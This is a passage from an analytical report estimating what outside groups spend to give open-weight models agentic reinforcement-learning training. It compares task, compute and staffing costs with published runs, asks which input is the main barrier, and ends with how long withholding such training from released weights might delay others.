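| Trial and failed runs | $10,800 | $226,000 | Assumed: one failed run, plus eight comparisons in the high case |
| Sandboxes | $7,100 | $98,900 | E2B's prices. Assumed: 20 or 40 minutes per rollout |
| Judging | $500 | $64,400 | Assumed: 0.8 or 14 cents per rollout |
| Testing | $1,300 | $28,900 | Assumed: two or ten tests of 1,440 rollouts |
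| Staff | $320,000 | $768,000 | Assumed: 20 or 48 person-months |
| **Total** | **$750,500** | **$5,643,600** | |

Tasks are the largest item in both cases, costing about 19 times as much as GPU training in the low case and 10 times as much in the high case. Task and training costs would be about equal only if a group bought the cheapest tasks and trained in the most expensive way. At $2,000 each, 100 more tasks would cost more than the final run.

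In the high case, the tasks would cost far more than the training even if the GPU estimate were wrong by a wide margin. At the $6.88 an hour that EconoTimes gave for an H200 in late November, the training would cost $572,000 instead of $383,400, which would still be one-seventh of what the tasks cost.

Two hundred dollars per task may be too little for tasks like Mercor's. According to Mercor (2026), managers, vice presidents and managing directors with at least ten years' experience at leading firms wrote its benchmark tasks. Such people probably charge more than $100 an hour, and even at that rate $200 would pay for only two hours to invent an assignment, solve it and write the grading criteria.

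Some of these task prices come from companies that sell environments, as does Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 of computing per task, which would make a $2,000 task look reasonable. The final run in this budget uses only $5 to $79 of computing per task, so an outside group has much less reason than a large laboratory to pay extra for a task to avoid wasting computing. A faulty task can still teach the model the wrong thing, however.

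Buying fewer tasks is the most obvious way to save money. Mercor reports that training on 874 tasks in its January run nearly doubled an open-weight model's score on its benchmark. Buying that many would cost $175,000 to $1.75 million. A group could start with a few hundred, check that the model learns from them, and order more only if the score keeps rising. Tasks generated by a language model, like those Paper Instruments used, could cost much less, but people would still have to check them.

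### What the money buys

The best evidence for the smallest budget is the 9B model that Ivison and colleagues trained. It gained 9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and much of what it learned was useful elsewhere. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.2% to 55.3%, although it had trained on terminal tasks rather than the repository repair which that benchmark tests. On AIME, a mathematics competition, its score rose from 72.2% to 93.3%, partly because it learned to use the terminal for geometry problems. It also improved by 8 to 14 points on Terminal-Bench Lite in three harnesses it had not trained with.

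The trained model beat Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on Terminal-Bench 2.0. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1 it scored 14 points below the released Qwen3.6-27B and 34 points below the 122B model that Yang and colleagues trained. The budget makes most sense for a group that needs a model small enough to run cheaply.

Runs on the software budget gained 15 to 19 points in 2025, but a group that repeated them today would get a worse agent than the trained 9B model. DeepSWE's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 42.2% to 59% when the team generated 16 patches per task and used tests and a judging model to choose one, but a user would have to pay for 16 attempts at every task to get that result. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.1 solved 68.4% with one attempt per task and no extra training.

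A newer starting model would give a better final score but probably a smaller gain, as Ivison and colleagues found with Qwen3.6-27B. Spending $141,000 or more on a model of this size is therefore risky unless a small trial shows that it can still improve on the tasks.

Training on commissioned office tasks has brought outside groups' models closer to the leading ones, at least on Mercor's benchmark. Besides the 397B model's 11-point gain, Mercor reports that the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B beat Claude Opus 4.5 after the same kind of training. In February, a model trained from GLM-4.7 on about 2,000 of Mercor's tasks ranked first in corporate law and fourth overall.

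The company that reported these results wrote both the benchmark and the training tasks, which it sells. The two sets share no documents or instructions, but they have the same format and cover the same three professions, so a group whose work looks different might gain less. Even the trained 397B model failed nearly three-quarters of the tasks on a single attempt.

On general computer work, the gap to the leading models is larger. The 35B model that Hu and colleagues fine-tuned reached 24.5% on MyPCBench, while the open-weight Kimi-K3 scored 66.9% and GPT 5.5 scored 85.0%, counting a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. OpenAI has released stronger models since then, so the gap is probably at least 60 points. Reinforcement learning might have narrowed it more than imitation did, but none of the published gains in the table of runs is large enough to close it.

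## Whether environments, compute or expertise is the main barrier

Here, the main barrier means the input that would most improve what a given outside group can train if it were free. Evidence can show which input that is. The term can also mean the largest expense, the slowest job or whatever a team had to do without. The largest expense may not be the main barrier in the sense used here. Staff cost the most in the budget for a 32B model, but a team of good engineers with no GPUs would gain far more from free GPUs than from an extra engineer at no cost. The main barrier therefore depends on the group and on what it wants to train.

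### Three answers and who gives them

Barber and Denain call creating good environments and tasks a key bottleneck, and warn that extra compute may be wasted without them. One founder told them that the difficulty of making enough good tasks was the limit on the company's revenue. They also cite the researcher Kevin Lu, who has argued that scaling up environments is one of the main challenges to further AI progress. Mercor expects better data to close the next part of the gap between open models and the leading ones.

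Mercor and several of the interviewees sell environments or tasks, but people with no financial stake in them hold the same view. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that more practice in a fixed world mainly improves skill under that world's rules and can't replace practice in new worlds. Most of these people have large laboratories in mind. A laboratory that already has engineers and GPUs will naturally find environments scarce, but an outside group may lack all three.

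The case for compute as the main barrier comes from groups that had to stop early or scale down. Raoof and colleagues couldn't repeat their comparison at 32B, and *Terminal-Bench-RL*'s developer couldn't afford a full run. *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes* replaced a 32B model with a 4B one because training the larger model wouldn't fit on eight H100s. It might have fit with a different setup, since six of the eight GPUs were generating rollouts and the team could have tried training an adapter.

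Chen and colleagues call this kind of training "as much of an infrastructure problem as an algorithm one", which supports the view that expertise is the main barrier. A founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories trailing the leaders often prefer SFT because large reinforcement learning systems are hard to get working. But some of the evidence for expertise also supports environments as the main barrier. In the reproduction log, infrastructure is described as the hard part and, a few lines later, the availability of data as the gating factor. Chen and colleagues' GPUs stood idle partly because the tasks were too easy.

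### What compute says about the price of a task

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that large laboratories should pay much more for each task. They wrote it for Mechanize, which sells tasks. They treat tasks and compute as complements, so each is worth more when there is more of the other, and they conclude that saving money on tasks wastes expensive GPU time.

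To estimate that GPU time, they start from rollouts of about 100,000 tokens and assume that the length will grow fivefold in a year. They price the tokens at $15 per million, which Grok 4's customers paid at the time, because a laboratory could sell the same computing to customers. With 64 rollouts per task, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, one use of a task costs

500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480,

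and five uses over the task's lifetime cost $2,400. Erdil and colleagues concluded that paying $100 for such a task would make little sense, and predicted in August 2025 that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars. By the start of 2026, the usual prices that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave were still lower than that.

Ryan Greenblatt, writing for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a lower range of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, assuming 100 to 1,000 rollouts at 10 cents to $1 each. A reader objected that this was too low by a factor of 10 to 100, since a training run might have 100 steps with 100 rollouts each. But those 10,000 rollouts would normally be spread over hundreds of tasks, so their total cost is not the cost of a single task.

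Outside groups spend much less per task than Erdil and colleagues assume:

| Estimate or run | Rollouts per task | Compute per rollout | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, large laboratory | 320 | $7.50 | $2,400 |
| Greenblatt, large laboratory | 100 to 1,000 | $0.10 to $1 | $10 to $1,000 |
| slime example, one use of each task | 8 | $0.97 to $1.48 | $8 to $12 |
| SkyRL-Agent, whole run | 14 | $0.28 | $4 |
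| DeepSWE, whole run | 23 | $0.35 | $8 |
| 397B office budget, final run | 16 to 48 | $0.34 to $1.64 | $5 to $79 |

The last four rows use the GPU prices from earlier sections, and the slime row would be a third higher at the November median price. The price of a rollout falls within or close to Greenblatt's range. The cost per task is low mainly because outside groups run far fewer rollouts on each task.

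By Mechanize's own logic, an outside group training on code should use cheap tasks. At SkyRL-Agent's price per rollout, the group would have to run about 700 rollouts on a $200 task before the compute cost as much as the task did. A public task costs well under a dollar to download and store.

### Where that logic fails

Even if tasks and compute are complements, a group needn't spend the same amount on both. A bakery needs flour and an oven, but that doesn't tell it how to divide its budget. If the result depends on task spending T and compute spending C as

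T^a × C^b,

the best ratio of T to C is a to b. A group that spends more on compute should then spend proportionally more on tasks, as Erdil and colleagues predict, but the formula doesn't say that the two amounts should be similar.

The limited information on laboratories' spending suggests that environments aren't the main barrier. According to Barber and Denain, Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI's research computing was projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026. These figures give only a rough idea of the ratio between the two expenses, because they come from different companies and the second covers much more than reinforcement learning.

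A bad task wastes staff time as well as compute. The whole budget for a 32B model comes to $31 to $86 for each of its 4,500 tasks, and most of that is for staff. Repairs clearly helped Ivison and colleagues' 9B model, so a group can justify spending several dollars to check or repair a free task.

The logic fails completely when no public tasks train the skills the job requires. A bank that wants an agent to prepare credit memos can't substitute free bug-fixing tasks for relevant ones, however cheap its GPUs are. It has to compare the price of relevant tasks with the value of an agent that can do the work.

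If one rollout of a very long task occupied an H100 for 12 hours, it would cost about $35, and a group of eight would cost $283. At that price, it could make sense to pay an expert to write or check each task.

### Changing one input at a time

The closest thing to a direct test comes from He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and varied the number of environments, tasks or rollouts per task while holding the other two fixed. Their measure of error was

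L = −log(success rate on held-out tasks),

and they fitted curves of the form L = K × D^(−α) + L∞. Here D is the amount of one input, L∞ is the error that more of it can't remove, and a larger α means that error falls faster. The table gives their results for an 8B model on mathematics with a code tool, plus a separate estimate for model size.

| Input | α | Reduction in removable error when it doubles |
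|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% |
| Model size | 0.30 | 19% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Rollouts per task | 0.11 | 7% |

Adding environments helped more than adding tasks, and adding tasks helped more than adding rollouts, in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and type of work tested. Extra GPUs would therefore help least if a group used them only to run more rollouts of the same tasks. Using them to train a larger model should help more.

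The type of environment matters as well. He and colleagues distinguish new worlds, such as another repository or app, from variants of the same world with different tools or rules. In one software test, they replaced 64 variants of a single repository with eight variants of each of eight repositories. With the same compute, success on unseen repositories rose from 18.0% to 26.1%.

The team estimates that a new world remains the best purchase until it costs about $40, including the cost of running it. OpenSWE's environments cost $32 each to build, which is below that limit, but $163 for each one kept, which is well above it. A $20,000 website copy costs 500 times the limit. The limit is only a rough guide because it depends on the team's costs and small models, but it suggests that an outside group should use free worlds first.

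Variety is not the only thing that matters, though. The tasks that worked best for Raoof and colleagues in reinforcement learning all shared one software environment. How He and colleagues divided their money changed the success rate by only about one percentage point at their smallest budgets, but by more than eight points when the budget was at least eight times larger.

### The barrier for each kind of work

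The entries below are judgements about which input would help most if it were free. A specialist agent does one kind of job in familiar surroundings, while a broad agent has to work in unfamiliar ones.

| Work | Narrow specialist | Broad agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code and terminals | Compute, or expertise for a group without strong coding agents | Compute |
| Tool calls | Expertise | Environments, up to several hundred |
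| Websites | A working copy of the right site | Environments |
| Office work | Tasks, unless the group can use its own files | Tasks and environments |
| Tasks lasting many hours | Compute and expertise | Compute and expertise |

#### Code and terminals

Public software engineering tasks are plentiful, and OpenSWE alone has ten times as many as Together AI used for DeepSWE. A group still has to choose among sources carefully, because even the ten best in Raoof and colleagues' SFT ranking led to scores from 11% to 32% on a sample of SWE-bench Verified. Published rankings are free, so a group doesn't have to repeat most of the work of comparing sources.

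Expertise has also become easier to buy. In Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues' test, the best agents built a working training system for $11 to $85 in API fees. Claude Opus 5.5 also matched or beat the human-built systems on the benchmark's five other jobs, which included pretraining a small model and serving a large one. Most of the open-weight agents did much worse on the reinforcement learning job, so a group that can't use the leading closed models may still find that expertise is the main barrier.

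For everyone else, the remaining possible barrier is compute. A run on a 9B model costs thousands of dollars, which is a barrier for a student but not for most companies. The more likely problem for a company is that the newest open-weight models already do this work well, so training them gains less.

#### Tool calls

Training on very few environments can be worse than no training. In *Agent World Model* (2026), performance fell sharply after training on 10 generated environments, improved substantially with 100 and rose further with 526. The project has released 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks, so outside groups can now get this kind of variety for free.

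Adding environments brings diminishing returns. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that a model's average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of environments grew from 0 to 1,978, with smaller improvements after 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports good results from only 85 environments and 2,575 tasks. It also reports diminishing returns, because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. That comparison is weak, since the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10.

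Having the tasks may not be enough if the model rarely earns a reward on them. Surge AI, which sells environments, trained Qwen3.5-122B on office and tool-use tasks that typically take 25 to 40 turns or more. With a pass-or-fail reward, the model earned any reward in four attempts on only 16.8% of the tasks, and a 35B model did so on 2.4%. Rewarding the share of criteria that an attempt met raised the 122B model's figure to 82.7%.

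Surge AI also used SFT before reinforcement learning. The two stages together raised the model's score by 9.6 points on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tool-use tasks, and by 5.3 points on τ²-Bench. Another thousand tasks of the same difficulty would have done little to fix the lack of reward, but someone who knew how to redesign the grader could fix it without buying anything. The table therefore lists expertise as the main barrier for a tool-use specialist.

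#### Websites and office work

Coding agents have made it cheap to copy websites, but a group still needs someone to check that the copies work. A specialized agent might need only one good copy, while a broad web agent needs many. WebHarbor's free sites are a reasonable place to start for a broad agent.

The shortage of tasks is clearest in office work, and tasks were the largest cost in the budget for a 397B model. Mercor's tasks cover only three professions, and a group that wanted an agent for many more would need experts in each.

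The shortage affects some groups much less than others. Barber and Denain say Cursor, which makes a code editor, can build tasks from its users' data. A law firm likewise has documents, finished work and people who can judge it. The main barrier for such a firm may be expertise, since it has probably never written a grader.

#### Tasks lasting many hours

A group can now make very long software tasks automatically. In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) built 100,000 tasks from code changes in 10,000 public repositories. Half of the tasks came from changes that added over 1,000 lines of code. They also joined some tasks in groups of five to make even longer ones.

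Qwen3.5-9B's score on FrontierSWE, a set of very hard engineering problems, rose from 10.2% to 26.4% after fine-tuning on 40,820 successful rollouts from Kimi K3 and then reinforcement learning on 8,000 tasks. On average, the model worked on each problem for 3.6 hours and made 648 tool calls. The final score kept rising as the number of reinforcement learning tasks increased from 1,000 to 8,000.

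The team used 32 Nvidia H800 GPUs but doesn't say how long the run took. One pass through the 8,000 tasks takes 250 updates. If each update took as long as the model's average rollout on Terminal-Bench 2.0 or FrontierSWE, the pass would take 6 to 37 days and cost $18,000 to $112,000 at H100 prices. The teacher's rollouts would add about $41,000 even if each successful one cost only $1.

*KLong* (2026) calls ordinary reinforcement learning infeasible for tasks that take more than 12 hours. If every update had to wait for a 12-hour rollout, 100 updates would take 50 days, however many GPUs the group rented. *KLong* instead starts with a short time limit, raises it in stages, and divides each rollout into overlapping pieces for training.

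These tasks also need better engineering. *QwenGyre* (2026) describes rollouts that last hours and process around a million tokens. An ordinary harness can't save such a rollout and resume it later. If the generator is overloaded, the harness may time out, and the model then gets a bad score for a failure it didn't cause.

A well-designed environment can sometimes reduce the compute needed for training. When an agent practises machine learning, each of its actions may involve training another model, which makes rollouts very slow. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) avoids this with synthetic environments that run quickly. This helps only if the skills learned there carry over to full-sized problems.

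### What would change the answer

More public tasks would make the biggest difference in office work. If somebody released several thousand good tasks with a working set of office programs, many groups would face the same remaining barriers as in code. These groups would still have to handle long rollouts and judges, so expertise might matter more than it does in code.

Cheaper chips would help most with tasks lasting hours and with large models. They would do little for office agents as long as each task costs hundreds of dollars. Even free GPUs would cut the high budget for the 397B model by only about 7%.

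A better starting model can make difficult tasks usable for training, as the difference between Surge AI's two models suggests. It can also make training unnecessary. Better open-weight models may therefore matter more to a small group than free environments, compute or expertise.

Building environments automatically could reduce the shortage, and He and colleagues put the cost of one synthetic environment at about $4. But according to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a survey of these methods, about half of the Endless Terminals tasks that had built successfully were discarded because a strong model couldn't solve them in 16 attempts. The survey also warns that improvement on generated tasks may not carry over to tasks people write.

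Generated environments and tasks may also need some real ones alongside them. In He and colleagues' tests, adding synthetic environments made results worse than using real ones alone only once synthetic environments outnumbered real ones by about nine to one. For tasks, the limit was about three to one. A group with no real office environments might therefore be unable to make up for the shortage with synthetic ones.

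Coding agents are already reducing the need for expertise, especially when the target is clear. *PostTrainBench* found in March 2026 that agents could beat human engineers at improving a model on some narrow tasks, but not at general training. Better agents could change that, and might also write graders and build environments.

### If a developer withholds agentic training

As a safety measure, a developer might release the weights of a model that has had no agentic training, expecting outsiders to have difficulty doing that training themselves. How long this would delay them depends on whether their main barrier is environments, compute or expertise.

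If environments are the main barrier, outside groups would face a short delay for code and a longer one for jobs without public tasks. The delay could also end suddenly, since a single release of good tasks would help every group at once. The developer would have to watch what others publish and decide whether to release its environments separately from its models.

If compute is the barrier, withholding would stop small groups more effectively than companies or governments. The delay would shrink as GPU prices fell or training became more efficient. It would also be the easiest to estimate in advance, because a developer could use published runs to work out what the missing training would cost.

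If expertise is the barrier, the delay would vary widely between groups with the same budget, and a good public recipe or a better coding agent could remove much of that delay. The best agents in Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues' test were closed models, so their providers could refuse some customers. The providers would have little control once open-weight agents became equally good.

In all three cases, the effect also depends on other developers, because outsiders could start from another open-weight model that already has agentic training, or use one as a teacher, as Zhang and colleagues used Kimi K3. Before release, a developer could measure the delay directly by giving an independent team public tasks, a fixed budget and the model without agentic training, then seeing how much the team improves it.
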